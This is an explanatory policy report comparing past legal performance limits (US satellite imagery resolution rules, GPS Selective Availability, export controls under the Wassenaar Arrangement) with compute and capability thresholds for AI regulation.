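# Legal Limits on Technical Performance and What They Imply for AI Thresholds

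## What is a legal limit on technical performance, and what is it for?

A legal limit on technical performance is a rule that depends on a number describing what a product can do. Governments have written such rules for the sharpness of commercial satellite images, the accuracy of civilian GPS, the length of encryption keys, the weight and speed of drones, and the speed of computers and chips. Since 2023 they have also written them for artificial intelligence (AI), mostly by counting the arithmetic used to train a model. The property that the number measures is called a performance parameter. It is measured in metres for an image, bits for a key, grams for a drone, and operations for a computer.

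Most of these limits began as national security measures meant to keep an ability from foreign armies or terrorists. The civil drone rules exist to stop drones from hurting people and hitting aircraft. They are easier to enforce than rules aimed at an adversary because they usually apply to hobbyists who want to fly legally.

### From a number to a harm

Officials limit the sharpness of satellite images because of what buyers could do with them. A sharper image lets a buyer recognise smaller objects, such as the type of an aircraft on a runway, and a buyer who can do that can plan an attack on the runway. Sharpness is therefore a proxy for the buyer's abilities, and through them for the possible harm. Officials regulate it because, when they have to decide, they can measure sharpness but cannot measure the harm.

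In some industries, regulators limit the risk of harm directly. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite the US aviation standard that a failure preventing continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. They consider such limits ideal for AI too, but advise against relying on them yet because estimates of AI risk are so poor. Nobody has records of terrorists' use of language models that compare to the failure records aircraft engineers work from.

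So the regulator relies on the chain instead, and either link can fail. For AI, Koessler and colleagues describe the chain as running from training compute (the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model) to the model's capabilities, and then to risk. Capabilities are an imperfect guide to risk because harm also depends on how many malicious people get hold of the model, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. Compute is a worse guide still because it is one step further from risk.

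Training compute is a looser guide to a model's capability than it may look. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, explains that a model's average prediction error falls fairly smoothly as training compute grows, but its practical abilities can jump suddenly. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, but performance rose well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 training operations. Some researchers think such jumps are an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring. The article replies that all-or-nothing outcomes are often the ones that matter, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. Either way, a regulator who sets a compute threshold cannot know exactly which abilities will fall below it.

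Some dangerous products also score low on the proxy. Researchers set MegaSyn, a molecule-design tool for drug discovery, to look for poisons, and it found tens of thousands of toxic candidates in under six hours. The article cites it as an example of risk from smaller, specialised models, which a general threshold for training compute would miss.

### Inputs and results

Image sharpness, the error of a position fix and an AI model's test score are results measured on the finished product, whereas training compute is an input, a measure of what went into making it.

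Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s, operations per second, measures speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares the amount to the distance a car has travelled. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute at which a legal rule takes effect. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump later revoked, required reports above 10^26. A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, as shown by tests, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. An example is the ability to give usable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon.

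Lawmakers had practical reasons to start with the input. Before a training run begins, developers can estimate how much compute it will take from the size of the model and the amount of data. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so an outsider can check the figure afterwards. Large amounts of compute are also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper that defends the approach, still calls compute "only a very crude proxy for capabilities and risk" and proposes following it with more precise criteria.

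The performance that a given input produces also changes over time. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites estimates that better training methods have had the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. At that pace, after three years, training with 10^25 FLOP produces the performance that took 1.6 × 10^26 at the start, while the statutory threshold stays the same. Fine-tuning and other improvements after the main training run, known as pretraining, can have the same effect as using 5 to 30 times more training compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats pretraining compute as a good example of a proxy that fails. Reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good answers, and the computing power a model uses while it works on a question have both become relatively more important.

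A result measure does not drift in this way, because half a metre is the same resolution however the engineers achieved it. An AI model's results, though, can be measured only after the developer has spent the money to build it, and they are harder to measure reliably. Technicians who measure the same satellite image should agree on its sharpness, but teams who test the same model may well disagree, because scores shift with the wording of the prompt and with whether the test questions were in the training data. It is also much easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one.

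Koessler and colleagues would use both compute and capability thresholds, with compute as a first filter and capability as the main reason to require extra safeguards. AI companies already set their own capability thresholds. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each of which ties stronger security and deployment controls to what a model can do. EU law also allows capability to count, since the European Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it.

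### Ceilings and triggers

A ceiling forbids anyone to exceed the number without special permission. For instance, US licences for commercial imaging satellites used to limit how sharp an image an operator could sell. A trigger leaves the activity legal but adds duties, such as registration, testing or reporting. An American hobbyist, for example, must register a drone that weighs 250 grams or more before flying it.

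One set of rules can contain both. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. The upper limit is slightly less than the compute used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, so it would be a ceiling below the existing state of the art. Sixteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, would reach the lower limit in about a week, which the drafters consider too much compute for a hobbyist to use by accident. Lower limits are harder to enforce. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and argues that, as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, finding hidden computing facilities is the first task to become unmanageable.

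No country has adopted the draft treaty. Nearly all the AI thresholds in law are triggers, and *Beyond Training* (2026) describes this pattern as broadly established across advanced economies. Most civil drone thresholds are triggers too. The limits on satellite images, GPS and encryption were ceilings, which is a reason to be cautious about applying their lessons to AI.

A ceiling blocks every sale above the limit, so companies have good reason to fight the limit. Once a foreign competitor sells something better, the ceiling no longer keeps the capability from anyone and only hurts domestic sellers. A trigger requires paperwork and perhaps some expensive testing, so companies have less reason to campaign against it and more reason to build products that fall just below it. Foreign competition also undermines a trigger less, because the regulator still learns what the companies within its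 reach are doing. The collapse of a ceiling is therefore weak evidence that a trigger at the same number would have failed.

In practice the two overlap. Heavy enough duties have the same effect as a ban, and a permission requirement is only paperwork if officials always grant permission.

### Where a limit binds

The rule has to catch someone at some moment, and there are four places where it can do so.

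A legal limit can apply to the design of a product. The European Union requires heavy lorries to have a limiter that holds them to 90 km/h, and a software company can build a shorter encryption key into the version of a program it sells abroad. Design rules are easy to enforce because there are few manufacturers and an inspector can examine one specimen of each model. They do little to stop an owner who is willing to tamper with the product.

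A government can also leave manufacturing unrestricted and control sale or export instead. Officials then assess the buyer as well as the product, but they lose most of their control at delivery. Rules on operation, such as speed limits or maximum flying heights, apply to every user throughout the product's life, so enforcing them requires monitoring many people.

The last point applies only to services that the state provides. The United States runs the GPS satellites and could make the civilian signal less accurate without anyone else's cooperation. Users cannot violate such a limit, but they can correct for the error or use another signal.

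AI rules apply at several of these points. Duties tied to training compute begin while a company is still developing the model, which corresponds to design. A capability threshold can take effect at release, and chip controls take effect at export. AI has no real counterpart to the GPS signal. The nearest is a model that runs only on its developer's servers, but there the company, rather than the state, controls performance.

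An export control can also target how a product is used after export. A 2026 rule, the Department of Commerce's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, requires a licence to export advanced chips to overseas data centres that remotely supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The requirement applies even if the chips themselves never enter China.

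### Export licences and the Wassenaar Arrangement

Most performance limits set for national security work through export licensing. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the licensing system for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the product's technical characteristics, its destination, the end user and the end use.

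The exporter first looks for the product on a control list, whose entries often include numerical values. If an entry fits, the exporter takes its classification number and checks it against a chart of countries. A cross in the destination's box indicates a licence requirement. Most commercial products not on the list need no licence, according to the International Trade Administration, though a suspicious customer or a military end use can make one necessary.

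A value on a control list is formally a ceiling, but depending on how officials handle licence applications, the same value could work almost as a trigger for record-keeping or almost as a prohibition. For less sensitive goods, a government may issue a general licence, which lets companies ship freely to approved countries if they keep records. For the most sensitive goods, it may examine each sale, require a promise that the buyer will not pass the goods on, and check after delivery that they are where they should be.

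Export controls are easier to evade if each country draws its own list. The 42 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has operated since 1996, therefore agree on common lists. The arrangement succeeded COCOM, the Western export control body of the Cold War, but includes Russia; China is not a member. One list covers munitions, and the other covers nine categories of dual-use goods and technologies, including computers, sensors and lasers, navigation, and telecommunications and information security. The WTO describes the arrangement's decisions as politically binding. The arrangement issues no licences; each member applies the lists through its own law and decides on its own exports.

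The selection criteria for dual-use goods, reprinted in Wassenaar Arrangement (2018), help explain why so many controls contain numbers. An item should be a major or key element in military capabilities. Members also consider whether they can control its export effectively, whether another regime already covers it, and whether they can write "a clear and objective specification of the item". With a numerical limit, a customs officer who cannot judge a camera's military importance can still compare its data sheet with a list.

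Members decide by consensus, so one state can block a change. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a review of 2025 by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that a Russian veto blocked several additions to the lists and that the EU and a growing number of states then adopted controls on those items outside the arrangement. Members still agree on uncontroversial changes. In December 2025 they removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that no longer had military significance, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025).

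Another selection criterion is foreign availability, meaning whether buyers can get an equivalent product from suppliers outside the regulator's reach. If they can, a control mostly hurts the exporters who obey it. Under the US Bureau of Industry and Security's definition, a product has foreign availability if a country can actually obtain it from a non-US source, at comparable quality and in quantities large enough to make the US control ineffective. According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, a product ordinarily does not count as available to a non-controlled country if buyers there can get it only under a comparable licence from a cooperating government.

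A company that wants a control lifted on these grounds has to document the rival product, including its key performance elements, production quantities and market demand. The company can then compare the products on the parameter that defined the controlled item to show that the control has stopped working. Even a successful comparison may not be enough, because the government can suspend the test for a whole class of goods, as it did for encryption products, according to a note in the U.S. Code.

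## What happened to US limits on the sharpness of satellite images?

From the 1990s, the US government used operating licences to limit how sharp an image American satellite companies could sell. It loosened the limits as foreign companies caught up or announced that they would. Since 2020, a company's obligations have depended mainly on whether someone else already sells the same data. During the 2026 war on Iran, officials asked the companies to hold back recent images of the region, but did not invoke their licensing powers.

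### What one pixel covers

The usual measure of sharpness is ground sample distance, the width of ground that one pixel covers. A smaller distance means a sharper picture. Halving the distance quadruples the number of pixels on an object, because each pixel covers half the length and half the width. A car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide has an area of about 8 square metres, so it fills about 8 pixels at 1 m, 32 at 0.5 m and 130 at 0.25 m. At 10 m it fills less than a tenth of a pixel.

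At a resolution of 10 m, an analyst can find a runway but not the aircraft parked on it. *U.S. National Security and Economic Interests in Remote Sensing* (Vedda 2009), a policy history written for the Pentagon's imagery agency, reports that such images caused little alarm because their military use was limited. Concern began at about 1 m, where an analyst can pick out individual vehicles and recognise specific types of aircraft. At that resolution a car is a smudge four or five pixels long, but a fighter jet is about 15 pixels long, which is enough to show the shape of its wings.

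At 0.5 m the car is nine pixels long and nearly four wide, so an analyst can estimate its size and tell it from a lorry. At 0.3 m an image shows large crowds and the types and colours of vehicles, according to L3Harris (2023), a company that makes satellite sensors. It does not show an individual person unless they cast a distinctive shadow.

### From Landsat to the half-metre limit

In 1984 Congress passed a law to transfer Landsat, the government's programme of mapping satellites, to a private operator. The attempt failed, and in the eight years before Congress replaced the law, no American company applied to fly its own imaging satellite. One obstacle was that the law required operators to sell to every customer on the same terms, which ruled out bulk discounts and exclusive deals. Landsat's best images had a resolution of 30 m. France's SPOT satellite began supplying 10 m images in 1986,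 and by the fourth year its operator was outselling Landsat.

The Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992 reduced the duty, requiring private operators only to make their raw data available to the governments of the countries they photographed. The first licence followed within four months. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), a part of the Commerce Department that also runs the civilian weather satellites, issues the licences.

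President Clinton's directive of March 1994 set no fixed limit on resolution because its drafters expected the technology to keep advancing in the US and abroad. It told officials to review licence applications case by case and to look favourably on systems whose capabilities "are available or are planned for availability in the world marketplace". A company could therefore support its application by pointing to a foreign satellite that was planned but not yet launched. Vedda observes that the wording seems to keep American companies behind their foreign rivals, but that in practice the Commerce Department issued licences that kept them ahead.

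Lockheed received a licence for its Ikonos satellite a month later. The first Ikonos was lost in a launch failure in April 1999, but the backup reached orbit that September and became the first commercial satellite to take 1 m images. Anyone who could pay could now get pictures that only a few governments had been able to take before.

Those who wanted strict controls feared that enemies would use the images to plan attacks. *A Political History of U.S. Commercial Remote Sensing, 1984-2007* (Thompson, 2007) describes a scenario in which a hostile state such as Iran buys very sharp images of an American base in Qatar, finds the command buildings and attacks them with missiles. Their opponents stressed the value of the images to science, business and foreign policy.

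Officials tried to satisfy both sides by putting conditions on licences. They made companies wait at least 24 hours before distributing images sharper than 1 m, and limited what foreign ground stations could order a satellite to photograph. After a new presidential directive in 2003, they permitted sharper images and dropped the 24-hour wait for images no sharper than 0.5 m.

The limit on general sales was also half a metre until 2014. A company could fly a sharper camera and sell its full output to US intelligence agencies, but it had to degrade the images before selling them to anyone else. According to *DigitalGlobe Wins Permission To Sell Higher Resolution Imagery*, two satellites had cameras sharper than the limit, GeoEye-1 (0.41 m) and WorldView-2 (0.46 m). The limit was easy to enforce because there were very few companies to watch and the government was a major customer of all of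 them.

The government also had a reason to be lenient because it was a customer. The 2003 directive told agencies to rely on commercial images as far as practical. That year the imagery agency awarded the American company DigitalGlobe a contract worth more than $500 million to support a new half-metre satellite. The security agencies that advised on licences now depended on the licensed companies, and a company that lost foreign sales would need more support from the government.

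### The change of June 2014

DigitalGlobe asked for a looser limit in May 2013. Officials normally answered such requests within 120 days, but this one took about a year. Clark (2014) reported in *DigitalGlobe cleared to sell sharpest images to all buyers* that the Commerce Department consulted defence and intelligence officials, and that the White House gave final approval. When the decision came in June 2014, DigitalGlobe also thanked the State Department for its support.

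The new limit was 0.25 m for black-and-white images and 1 m for colour. DigitalGlobe could immediately sell full-sharpness images from its existing satellites. It had to wait six months before selling the sharper images from WorldView-3, a satellite with 0.31 m resolution due for launch that August. Accounts differ on whether the six months ran from the launch or from the start of operations. The delay gave government customers earlier access to the sharpest images.

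The company based its case on foreign competition. Its main rival, Airbus, was selling 0.5 m images from French satellites whose cameras resolved about 0.7 m, using software to resample them. DigitalGlobe was degrading sharper images to the same nominal resolution. India had announced a 0.25 m satellite, Cartosat-3, and Japan was designing one sharper than 0.3 m. Aircraft and drones were also taking very sharp pictures at lower cost. DigitalGlobe's chief executive had told investors that the old limits were outdated and made it unreasonably hard to compete.

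Most of this competition had yet to appear when the limit changed. No foreign satellite operator in Clark's account was selling images sharper than 0.5 m at the time. NOAA's *Remote Sensing License Tiering* (2022) compares American satellites with their rivals. The sharpest foreign images for sale that it lists are 0.30 m, from two French satellites that began operating in late 2021, about seven years after WorldView-3's planned launch. India did launch Cartosat-3, but NOAA did not count it as a competitor because access to its data was so constrained.

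The half-metre limit was therefore still effective when the government gave it up, in the narrow sense that buyers could not easily get a sharper satellite image elsewhere. Officials could have waited for a rival to start selling sharper images, but satellites take years to build, and an American company that could not plan for such sales might have lost the market by then. The drawback of moving early was that foreign buyers got sharper images years sooner. Neither contemporary account includes an estimate of what an adversary could do with 0.25 m images that it could not do with 0.5 m images. The new limit matched the resolution India had announced and left room for the satellite DigitalGlobe was about to launch.

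### Shutter control and the purchase over Afghanistan

A limit on sharpness applies everywhere and all the time, so it is a clumsy way to protect a particular military operation. Licences therefore also let the Secretary of Commerce, after consulting the Secretaries of State and Defense, order a company to stop collecting or distributing images to the extent that a situation requires. Officials call this power shutter control. Operators disliked it because customers want a reliable supply, and critics objected on free-speech grounds. The Columbia Journalism Review article *Blind Spots* (2026) explains that such an order is largely safe from a First Amendment challenge because it is directed at a satellite company and not at a news publisher.

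According to CJR, the government has never formally invoked this power. When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, the government instead bought exclusive rights to the 1 m images of the country, which became known as "checkbook" shutter control. The purchase was simple because the only commercial satellite that could take such pictures, Ikonos, had an American licence. By 2009 Vedda thought the opportunity had passed, since many capable satellites would soon belong to companies that the United States did not license and could not count on buying out.

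### The separate limit on images of Israel

Israel is the only country whose territory has special protection in US satellite law. The Kyl-Bingaman Amendment of 1996 lets American companies collect and sell images of Israel only if they are no more detailed than those already available from commercial sources. France and India asked for similar protection and did not get it.

The amendment ties the limit to what foreign sellers offer rather than to a fixed figure, so the permitted sharpness should improve whenever theirs does. Officials still had to choose a number, and for years they used 2 m, at which the example car covers two pixels. In 2020 they changed it to 0.4 m, at which the car covers about 50 pixels. By then, according to the satellite-tracking site KeepTrack, NOAA had acknowledged that twelve companies in eight countries were offering images sharper than 2 m.

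Vedda predicted in 2009 that foreign satellites would eventually make the restriction pointless. Airbus was selling half-metre images by 2014, so the official limit seems to have lagged the market by at least six years. Even when the law requires a limit to follow the market, an official still has to check the market and have some reason to act on the findings.

### How the 2020 rule works

In July 2020 NOAA changed its ordinary licensing rules so that it judges each proposed satellite system against what customers can already buy. The regulation, 15 CFR Part 960, contains no fixed figure for sharpness.

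The process begins with the raw data that the system could collect. NOAA compares them with the data on the market, taking account of sharpness, the number and width of the colour bands, how often the satellite returns to the same place, and the time of day at which it passes over. Office of Space Commerce's *Tier Categorization* sets out the three possible results:

- Tier 1: a company or agency outside the US licensing system, such as a foreign operator, already offers substantially the same data.
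- Tier 2: substantially the same data are available, but only from American licensees.
- Tier 3: nobody offers substantially the same data.

Only Tier 3 systems can receive special temporary conditions, such as a ban on selling images from a certain sensor mode. These conditions last up to three years, which gives the government time to find other ways to protect itself, such as changing how it hides sensitive equipment. They can be extended only if the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State personally requests and justifies the extension.

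A system can also move to a lower tier before the three years are up. If foreign capabilities improve, the Secretary of Commerce can reclassify it after consulting the other two departments as appropriate. The company then has to meet only the new tier's conditions. NOAA has committed to updating its thresholds at least quarterly. Companies have a strong incentive to report what their rivals sell, and NOAA provides a form for doing so. A similar mechanism might suit AI thresholds, since the state of the art in AI also changes faster than legislation.

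As of its benchmark for the first quarter of 2022, NOAA had 66 licences in Tier 1, 8 in Tier 2 and 21 in Tier 3.

| Type of data | Best available foreign system | Best US system |
|---|---|---|
| Black-and-white images | 0.30 m | 0.25 m |
| Multispectral (colour-band) images | 0.7 m | 0.62 m |
| Video | 0.9 m | 0.5 m |
| X-band radar | 59 bits per square metre | 1,619 bits per square metre |

The US figures for images and radar are what the licences allowed, and the satellites themselves may perform less well. On sharpness alone, a new American camera with a resolution of 0.35 m would belong in Tier 1, because a French company already sold sharper images. A 0.27 m camera would probably fall into Tier 2, and a 0.15 m camera into Tier 3. The other factors can change the tier, since a 0.35 m system that photographed the same spot every hour might still be unique.

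The radar figures use a different unit because pixel size is a weaker guide to the quality of radar images, which are built from reflected radio waves. NOAA had switched to information density, which combines the fineness of the image with the strength of the signal relative to noise. NOAA treats two systems as comparable if their values are within 25% of each other. The benchmark also counts only data that customers can actually obtain, so it left out Cartosat-3, although that satellite's 0.25 m camera was as sharp as anything the United States had licensed.

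The first three-year period ended on 19 July 2023, and NOAA removed 39 conditions from the licences of Tier 3 systems. The Office of Space Commerce's *NOAA Eliminates Restrictive Operating Conditions From Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Licenses* reports that companies could now use certain imaging modes over more than 99% of the Earth's surface. The removed conditions included all the temporary ones on X-band radar and some on rapid repeat visits and on photographing objects in space. A few conditions stayed at the request of the Secretary of Defense, who must reconfirm them every year.

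The radar conditions ended because they expired. Foreign rivals are unlikely to have caught up by the summer of 2023, since in early 2022 the best licensed American system had about 27 times the information density of the best foreign one. Under the earlier licences, a company had to persuade officials to lift a restriction, as DigitalGlobe did over a year. Under the 2020 rule, a cabinet member has to ask for a restriction to continue, and in 2023 cabinet members did so in only a few cases.

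The same framework was still in force in 2025 and 2026. NOAA's *0648-0174 Supporting Statement Part A* cites the regulation as the basis for licensing in 2025, and SatNews (2026), a trade publication, described the three tiers as current practice in July 2026. In *Remote Sensing*, SIA, the American satellite industry's trade association, welcomes the system but asks for regular reviews, so that old conditions do not stay in place after foreign competition has made them useless.

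### Withheld images during the 2026 war on Iran

The United States and Israel began their attack on Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first days of the war, news organisations used commercial satellite images to report damage to American bases and to investigate a strike on an Iranian school. Many came from Planet Labs, a San Francisco company whose satellites photograph most of the Earth's land about once a day.

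On 6 March Planet imposed a four-day delay on new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones. A few days later it extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran and nearby allied bases. On 4 April it began withholding images of the region indefinitely, retroactive to about 9 March. It would release them only case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest.

Responsibility for these decisions is partly in dispute. Planet called the 14-day delay an independent decision, but three industry sources told Breaking Defense that officials had quietly urged companies to limit public access (*Nowhere to hide*, 2026). In April Planet told customers that the government had asked all satellite imagery providers to withhold images "voluntarily". Its larger American rival Vantor, formerly part of Maxar, said the government had not contacted it. Vantor had its own long-standing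 policy for conflicts. American Bazaar (2026) reported that it was restricting who could order new images or buy existing ones of areas where the United States and its allies were operating.

The companies restricted access themselves, in Planet's case at the government's request, and no official issued a shutter-control order. According to CJR, the 2020 changes limit formal restrictions to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary". An indefinite hold on a whole region would have been hard to justify under that limit, so a request was easier to defend than an order. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) reports an analyst's view that companies take such requests seriously because the US government is their largest customer.

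SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported that Planet began to reopen its archive of the region in early July. Planet had partly restored access by November. By then the restrictions had reached Gaza and southern Lebanon, well away from the main American bases.

Iran's attacks on American bases in the Gulf closely resemble the scenario Thompson described in 2007, but American images probably did not make them possible. CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used any, and Iran had other sources. In 2024 it acquired a satellite that a Chinese company had built and launched, and in May 2026 the US imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms for supplying Iran with images. Another Chinese company, MizarVision, kept publishing pictures of US forces. Airbus also kept supplying customers, though it would not discuss whether it applied delays.

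Iran even published its own satellite images of damaged US bases. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) recounts that the Washington Post located 128 of them and checked 109 against pictures from Sentinel-2, a European public satellite programme. The newspaper counted at least 228 damaged structures and items of equipment at 15 American military sites. Since Iran had these images, it had little need of Planet's. Journalists and aid organisations had fewer alternatives, and the ones they found were often less sharp or more expensive.

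A short delay is easier to justify. A picture of a parked aircraft is most useful to an attacker within hours or days, before the aircraft moves. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that a two-week delay solves the targeting problem and that he was not sure an indefinite hold adds anything. He suspected that the real reason for the indefinite hold was embarrassment over what the images had revealed.

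Planet withheld images by place and date, and none of the restrictions depended on sharpness. A limit of 0.5 m or even 1 m would have done little to hide a large base or a damaged building. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the Office of Space Commerce, said that foreign competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered images of the same places once the American companies stopped. The House Intelligence Committee has nevertheless asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government, which could give officials more control over American images but not over Chinese ones.

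## Did degrading the GPS signal keep accurate positioning from adversaries?

From March 1990 to May 2000, the United States deliberately made the civilian signal of the Global Positioning System (GPS) less accurate, a practice called Selective Availability (SA). This reduced accuracy for adversaries with ordinary receivers. But an adversary who also had a cheap correction signal could get positions more accurate than the US military's own specification, and by 1996 the US Coast Guard was broadcasting such a signal along the whole American coast. SA also affected the entire world at once, including American users, whereas Planet could withhold pictures of one region in 2026.

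### How a clock error becomes a position error

Each GPS satellite broadcasts its orbit and the exact time it sends its signal. A receiver records when the signal arrives and multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. The satellites are more than 20,000 km up, so the signal takes about 0.07 seconds to reach the ground.

The distance to one satellite places the receiver somewhere on a sphere around that satellite. A second distance narrows the position to the circle where two spheres meet, and a third narrows it to two points, one of them usually far from the Earth's surface. The receiver still needs a fourth satellite because it also has to work out the time, as Weeden (2025) explains in a history of GPS policy. Its cheap clock isn't accurate enough, since an error of a millionth of a second makes every distance wrong by 300 m. That error is the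 same for all four satellites, so the receiver can solve for it along with its three coordinates.

Errors in the satellites' clocks, however, vary from one satellite to the next, so the receiver cannot solve for them. Light travels 30 cm in a billionth of a second. If a satellite's time stamp is 150 billionths of a second too early, the signal seems to have travelled for that much longer, and the receiver calculates a distance 45 m too long.

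Selective Availability (SA) deliberately added errors to the GPS signal. The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), a study that Congress ordered, describes two components. Dither varied the timing of the satellites' clocks. Epsilon put false orbital data into the signal, so receivers calculated their positions using the wrong satellite locations. Military receivers had encryption keys that let them remove both errors.

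### Where the 100 metres came from

The designers of GPS planned two levels of service, expecting the military code to be accurate to 10 m and the civilian code to about 100 m. That gap would have given the armed forces a large advantage without any deliberate error in the civilian signal. Tests of the first satellites showed a much smaller gap. Civilian users were soon getting about 20 m, according to *Selective availability a bad memory for GPS developers and users*, a blog post by Spirent, which makes test equipment. The Pentagon's figure for the undegraded civilian signal was 30 m, compared with a military specification of 21 m.

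In the late 1970s the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended in a report limiting civilian GPS accuracy to between 300 and 500 m. The Pentagon first specified 500 m, then announced on 28 June 1983 that the limit would be 100 m. This final limit matched the accuracy the designers had originally expected from the civilian code.

Weeden finds little support for the claim, made in many histories, that President Reagan opened GPS to civilians after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983. The Pentagon had considered civilian needs since 1973 and announced a policy of civilian access in 1981, and the change to 100 m accuracy came two months before the shootdown. Reagan's statement after the shootdown did give civilian use lasting political support.

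The 100 m limit meant that 95% of the positions a receiver calculated would fall within 100 m of the true one, and half within 42 m. The Pentagon activated SA on 25 March 1990.

### How users cancelled the error

The remedy, differential GPS (DGPS), uses a second receiver at a point that surveyors have already located, and neither receiver needs a military key. Suppose this station's surveyed position puts it 21,000,000 m from a satellite, but its receiver measures 21,000,045 m. The station broadcasts a correction of −45 m for that satellite. A nearby fishing boat measures its distance from the same satellite as 21,020,045 m and subtracts 45 m to get 21,020,000 m. It does the same for every other satellite in view and then calculates its position.

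The method works because a clock error lengthens or shortens every user's measurement by the same amount. A false orbit is harder to correct because the resulting error depends on the user's location, so a correction becomes less exact as the boat moves away from the station. Wide-area systems therefore send a corrected orbit for each satellite.

DGPS also removes natural errors, such as atmospheric delays to the signal, because they are nearly the same for a station and a nearby boat. Its users therefore got better accuracy than an undegraded signal alone would have given them. By 1995, according to the National Research Council, commercial and government systems routinely gave accuracies approaching 1 m in most of the world's populated areas. Added equipment made up for the accuracy missing from the satellites' signal, which was still degraded, much as added tools can improve what an AI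 model can do.

SA's dithering of the satellite clocks did force stations to send corrections far more often. An undithered clock drifts by about 5 parts in 10 trillion, so the distance error after *t* seconds is *t* × 300,000,000 m/s × 5 × 10^-13. That error takes 1,333 seconds, about 22 minutes, to reach 0.2 m. The National Academies, the council's parent body, reported that the frequent corrections used most of the capacity of the Coast Guard's transmitters, leaving little room for other safety messages.

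According to the U.S. Coast Guard, its station at Montauk Point, New York, started the country's first continuous public DGPS broadcast on 15 August 1990. This was less than five months after the Pentagon activated SA. Nextgov's *DGPS sets new course in navigation* (1996) reported the opening of a 47-site network that reused a type of radio beacon the Coast Guard had been installing since 1924. The Coast Guard advertised an accuracy of 10 m or better, but one of its engineers said it was getting 0.8 to 1.5 m.

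The Department of Transportation wanted safer and more efficient air travel, which the deliberate errors in the GPS signal hindered. It set up the Wide Area Augmentation System, which broadcasts corrections from satellites over the United States. Weeden observes that one federal agency was by then running a programme to undo another's. The Pentagon regarded the new system as a threat to national security.

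### The Gulf War and the 1995 study

The Pentagon itself found SA inconvenient within a year. During the Gulf War of 1990-91 it had too few military receivers, and many soldiers used commercial ones they had brought or received from their families, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GPS in Peace and War*. The Pentagon therefore set the deliberate error to zero. It did so again at the start of the operation in Haiti in 1994, and both times it restored the 100 m limit afterwards. It evidently judged that degrading the signal would hurt its own troops more than it would hinder the enemy.

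Defence officials still supported SA when the National Research Council examined it. They argued that an adversary was much more likely to use the plain civilian signal than DGPS, which takes more effort and skill. They also argued that if an enemy did set up correction stations, American forces could find and destroy them or jam their broadcasts.

The council's committee thought this was too optimistic. Anyone sophisticated enough to operate GPS-guided weapons could also buy or build a correction station. The equipment was small and took less than an hour to install. It could broadcast at low power or in very short bursts, which would make it hard to find. A larger deliberate error would not have helped, since a station can correct a large error as well as a small one. Russia's satellite system, GLONASS, also offered an undegraded signal.

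The committee acknowledged that adversaries might not yet be using DGPS, so it based its argument on what they could soon do. In the early 1990s, SA may well have kept accurate positions from a poorly equipped group, but such a group was also unlikely to have a missile that could use that accuracy.

The committee also questioned how much the difference between 100 m and 30 m mattered. An accuracy of 100 m is enough to attack a city with chemical, biological or explosive weapons. Greater accuracy helps an attacker hit a small, valuable target, but only if the attacker knows the target's location just as precisely. The committee thought either accuracy was dangerous enough to justify jamming the signal in a war, and jamming would make degrading it largely unnecessary.

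It concluded that continued reliance on SA "will ultimately fail". The National Research Council recommended setting the error to zero immediately, keeping the option to restore it for three years, and then deactivating the feature. RAND, a think tank also studying GPS policy, was more cautious about ending SA, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Military Satellite System Vital to U.S. Economy, Study Says*.

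### Why the government stopped in 2000

In March 1996 the White House announced that it intended to end SA "within a decade", giving the armed forces time to prepare. The same policy led to a military programme, Navigation Warfare, to find other ways of denying GPS to adversaries.

The deliberate error ended almost six years early. Shortly after midnight Washington time on 2 May 2000, all the satellites stopped adding it within a minute or two. *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability*, an official set of measurements, compares the positions that a fixed station in Erlanger, Kentucky, calculated on the day before the change and the day after.

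| Date | Radius containing 95% of calculated positions |
|---|---|
| 1 May 2000, with SA | 45.0 m |
| 3 May 2000, without SA | 6.3 m |

The station had a high-quality receiver that corrected for delays in the upper atmosphere, so an ordinary handheld set would have been less accurate. Officials told the public to expect accuracy of 20 m or better, and nobody had to replace a receiver to benefit.

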